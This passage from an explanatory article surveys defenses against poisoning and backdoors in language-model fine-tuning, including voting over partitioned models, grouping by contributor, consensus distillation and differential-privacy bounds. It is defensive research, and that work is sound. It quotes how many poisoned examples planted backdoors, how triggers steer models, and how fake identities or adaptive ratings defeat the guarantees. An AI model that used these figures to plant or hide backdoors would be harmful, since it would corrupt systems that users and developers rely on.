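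The first token matters because it often decides whether an answer begins as a refusal. Later tokens matter too, but the guarantee that nothing changes rarely extends beyond a few words.

The paper's introduction reports a more favorable result of over 90% validity against nine changes, for more than 20 tokens. This is a collective guarantee, based on how many of 100 prompts an attacker could corrupt with the same nine changes. It is relevant if the attacker wants to affect many answers. But someone who plants a backdoor may care about only one kind of request, and the table's 26–55% is the better guide for a single chosen prompt.

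It is unclear how much the method lowers answer quality, because Ghitu and Wicker do not compare the 20 models' answers with those of one model trained on all the comparisons. They noticed that the answers were more stable toward the end because the models tended to use stock phrases or refuse, and that training each model on a small part of the data made this worse. Some of the guaranteed stability may therefore reflect bland answers.

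A second experiment shows more clearly how much computing this method needs. The team divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts of 100 and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each. Together, the models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to cause a different valid tool call. But an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3. Running all 500 models at once would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but it lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

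Training need not take more compute, since each model trains only on its own part of the data. In the preference experiment, the 20 models trained for 250 steps each, or 5,000 in total, the same number as the single model used for comparison in attack tests.

### Guarantees compared with attacks

A guarantee against nine poisoned examples would not cover the about 30 that gave Souly and colleagues' Llama model a backdoor, or the 212 comparisons that compromised Rando and Tramèr's reward model. The guarantee against 249 examples exceeds both numbers, but it applies to choosing tools, not to refusing harmful requests.

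To withstand $k$ changes, even a unanimous vote needs at least $2k+1$ models. Protecting against 212 reversed comparisons would therefore require splitting the data into 425 parts. With Anthropic's 42,500 harmlessness comparisons, each part would have 100, the same number as in the tool experiment. It is unknown whether 100 comparisons are enough to teach a model to be harmless.

The guarantee is also deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model. If it instead takes about 30 to control each model, as in Souly and colleagues' smallest dataset, an attacker would need about 330 well-placed examples to control 11 of 20 models. This estimate is only an extrapolation, and small parts of the dataset might be easier to poison.

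Ghitu and Wicker tested an attack far beyond what their guarantee covers. They poisoned about 10% of the comparisons to make models mention a chosen company, politician or topic after a trigger. Depending on the model and target, the attack succeeded 1% to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the 20 voting models. Voting may not explain the whole difference, because each of the 20 had seen only about a twentieth of the poison and trained for a twentieth as long.

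All 20 models also start from the same pretrained model. If that model already has a backdoor, every copy has it and the vote is unanimous, so partitioning the preference data protects only against poison in that data.

### Counting contributors instead of examples

Ordinary partitioning offers little protection against a contributor who supplies many examples. If a dishonest annotator's 212 comparisons were spread over 20 parts, each part would receive about 11, and the annotator could in principle influence every vote.

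A developer who knows where each example came from can put all of one contributor's data into the same part. That contributor can then change only one model, however many examples they supply. The earlier proof still works if $k$ counts dishonest contributors instead of poisoned examples. In the 15–5 vote, any four contributors could be dishonest without changing the answer.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved this kind of guarantee for federated learning in *FLCert*. Their system assigns each participant to a group by hashing a user ID that cannot change after registration, trains one model per group, and takes a vote among the models. With 1,000 participants and 500 groups, it was guaranteed to label at least 81% of handwritten digits correctly, whatever 100 dishonest participants did. An ordinary shared model had no such guarantee against even one dishonest participant.

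Cao and colleagues also tested the method on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with a small, older type of network that predicted the next word. For a modern language model that writes whole answers, the contributor-level guarantee is derived by combining their grouping with Ghitu and Wicker's vote on each token.

If provenance signatures identify the safety examples that a developer's own staff wrote, the developer can also copy those examples into every part, so no model has to learn refusals from a small fraction of the safety data. Each outsider still reaches only one part, so the guarantee against outsiders holds, but a dishonest member of staff could influence every vote. Levine and Feizi do something similar when an attacker can change only labels. They give every model all the images but only the labels from its own part.

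The guarantee holds only if one person can't pose as many people. Someone with ten accounts could influence ten votes. Signatures don't prevent this, because one person can hold many keys. Cao and colleagues point out that one powerful computer can simulate many fake participants. A company can check the identities of annotators it pays, but it has much less control over who rates a public chatbot.

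Developers also have to decide what to count as a contributor. In Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, for example, DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers to the safety prompts. If R1 counted as one contributor, all those answers would go into a single part, and the models trained on the other parts would learn nothing from them. If each prompt's writer counted as the contributor instead, the answers would be spread across the parts, and a compromised R1 could influence every vote.

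Keeping contributors separate does not guarantee a limit on each one's influence unless the separately trained models vote. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each data owner trains a separate expert module alongside a frozen public model, and a router chooses which experts process each token. A poisoned expert could influence the output for the tokens the router sends it, and the other experts could not outvote it, so the guarantee does not apply.

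### Learning only what the sources agree on

Running many models for every answer is expensive. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (July 2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, run them only while preparing the training data. They train one teacher on each source's data, have the teachers jointly write new answers to all the prompts, and train a single student on those answers. Their simplest rule scores each possible next token $v$ by the lowest probability that any teacher gives it,

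$$s(v) = \min_i \pi_i(v),$$

and then rescales the scores to add up to 1. If one teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01, its score is 0.01. Averaging would have given it 0.455. A second rule looks at how the teachers differ from the original model and accepts a change only if all of them moved in the same direction.

The team tested the second rule with four teachers that had all learned a useful task, recognizing what a user wants. One to three of them had also learned to give bad medical advice. The student gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of its medical answers, even when three of the four teachers were bad. It recognized what users wanted about 87% of the time, compared with 66% for the original model. A majority vote would offer no guarantee against three bad teachers out of four.

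However, requiring agreement lets any source block a lesson. In another test, three of four sources taught the model to end its answers with a joke. The joke appeared in none of 128 answers when all four teachers had to agree, and in 104 when three were enough. If refusals were taught this way, one source without them could stop the student from learning to refuse. But a lower threshold lets more harmful behavior through. In the medical test with a threshold of three, bad answers rose from 1 in 80 with one bad teacher to 36 in 80 with three.

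Narang and colleagues do not prove any limit on what a source can do. Their medical teachers all used the same data for the useful task, so the test did not involve independently collected datasets. The method also fails if one actor poses as several sources.

Rewriting the answers might help against backdoors in another way. If a dishonest source includes prompts with a trigger, the student trains on those prompts with answers that reflect the teachers' agreement. This resembles training against a known trigger, but the developer doesn't have to find the trigger. The main experiments involved no triggers, so this benefit is untested.

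### Limiting influence within one model

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a trained model, usually by capping each contribution and adding random noise. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) studies a version that protects each user equally, however many records they supply. Its purpose is privacy, but the mathematics also limits poisoning. If $p$ is the probability of a harmful answer without the dishonest users' data, then with $m$ dishonest users it is at most

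$$p' \le e^{m\varepsilon} p,$$

leaving out a small error term that practical versions add. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection and usually more noise. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $p = 1\%$, one dishonest user can raise the probability to at most 2.7%, and four can raise it to at most 55%. With five, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer rules anything out.

Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning without Peeking*, limit influence by giving the training process very little information. In the version they analyze for poisoning, each round compares two versions of a model and records only which one got more votes. If an attacker can change $m$ of $s$ votes in each of $b$ rounds, the probability that the final model differs is at most

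$$b\,\frac{2m+1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}.$$

This limit is useful only with a very large number of voters. For 150 rounds and one dishonest vote per round, it falls below 5% when each round has about 13 million votes. With the 7,473 math problems that Labiad and colleagues used for training, the limit is more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The main experiments measured learning and privacy, not poisoning. The gains were modest, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on new math problems rising from 77.3% to 78.6% after 300 rounds.

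Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) note in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that most work on guarantees assumes an attacker who poisons a fixed dataset before training begins. With live feedback, an attacker who rates a chatbot's answers can watch the model change and adjust their ratings in response. Early poisoned ratings can also change the answers that honest users see and rate, which spreads the effect to other parts of the data. A developer could prevent this spread by collecting a full round of ratings on answers from a fixed model that had learned nothing from earlier ratings.
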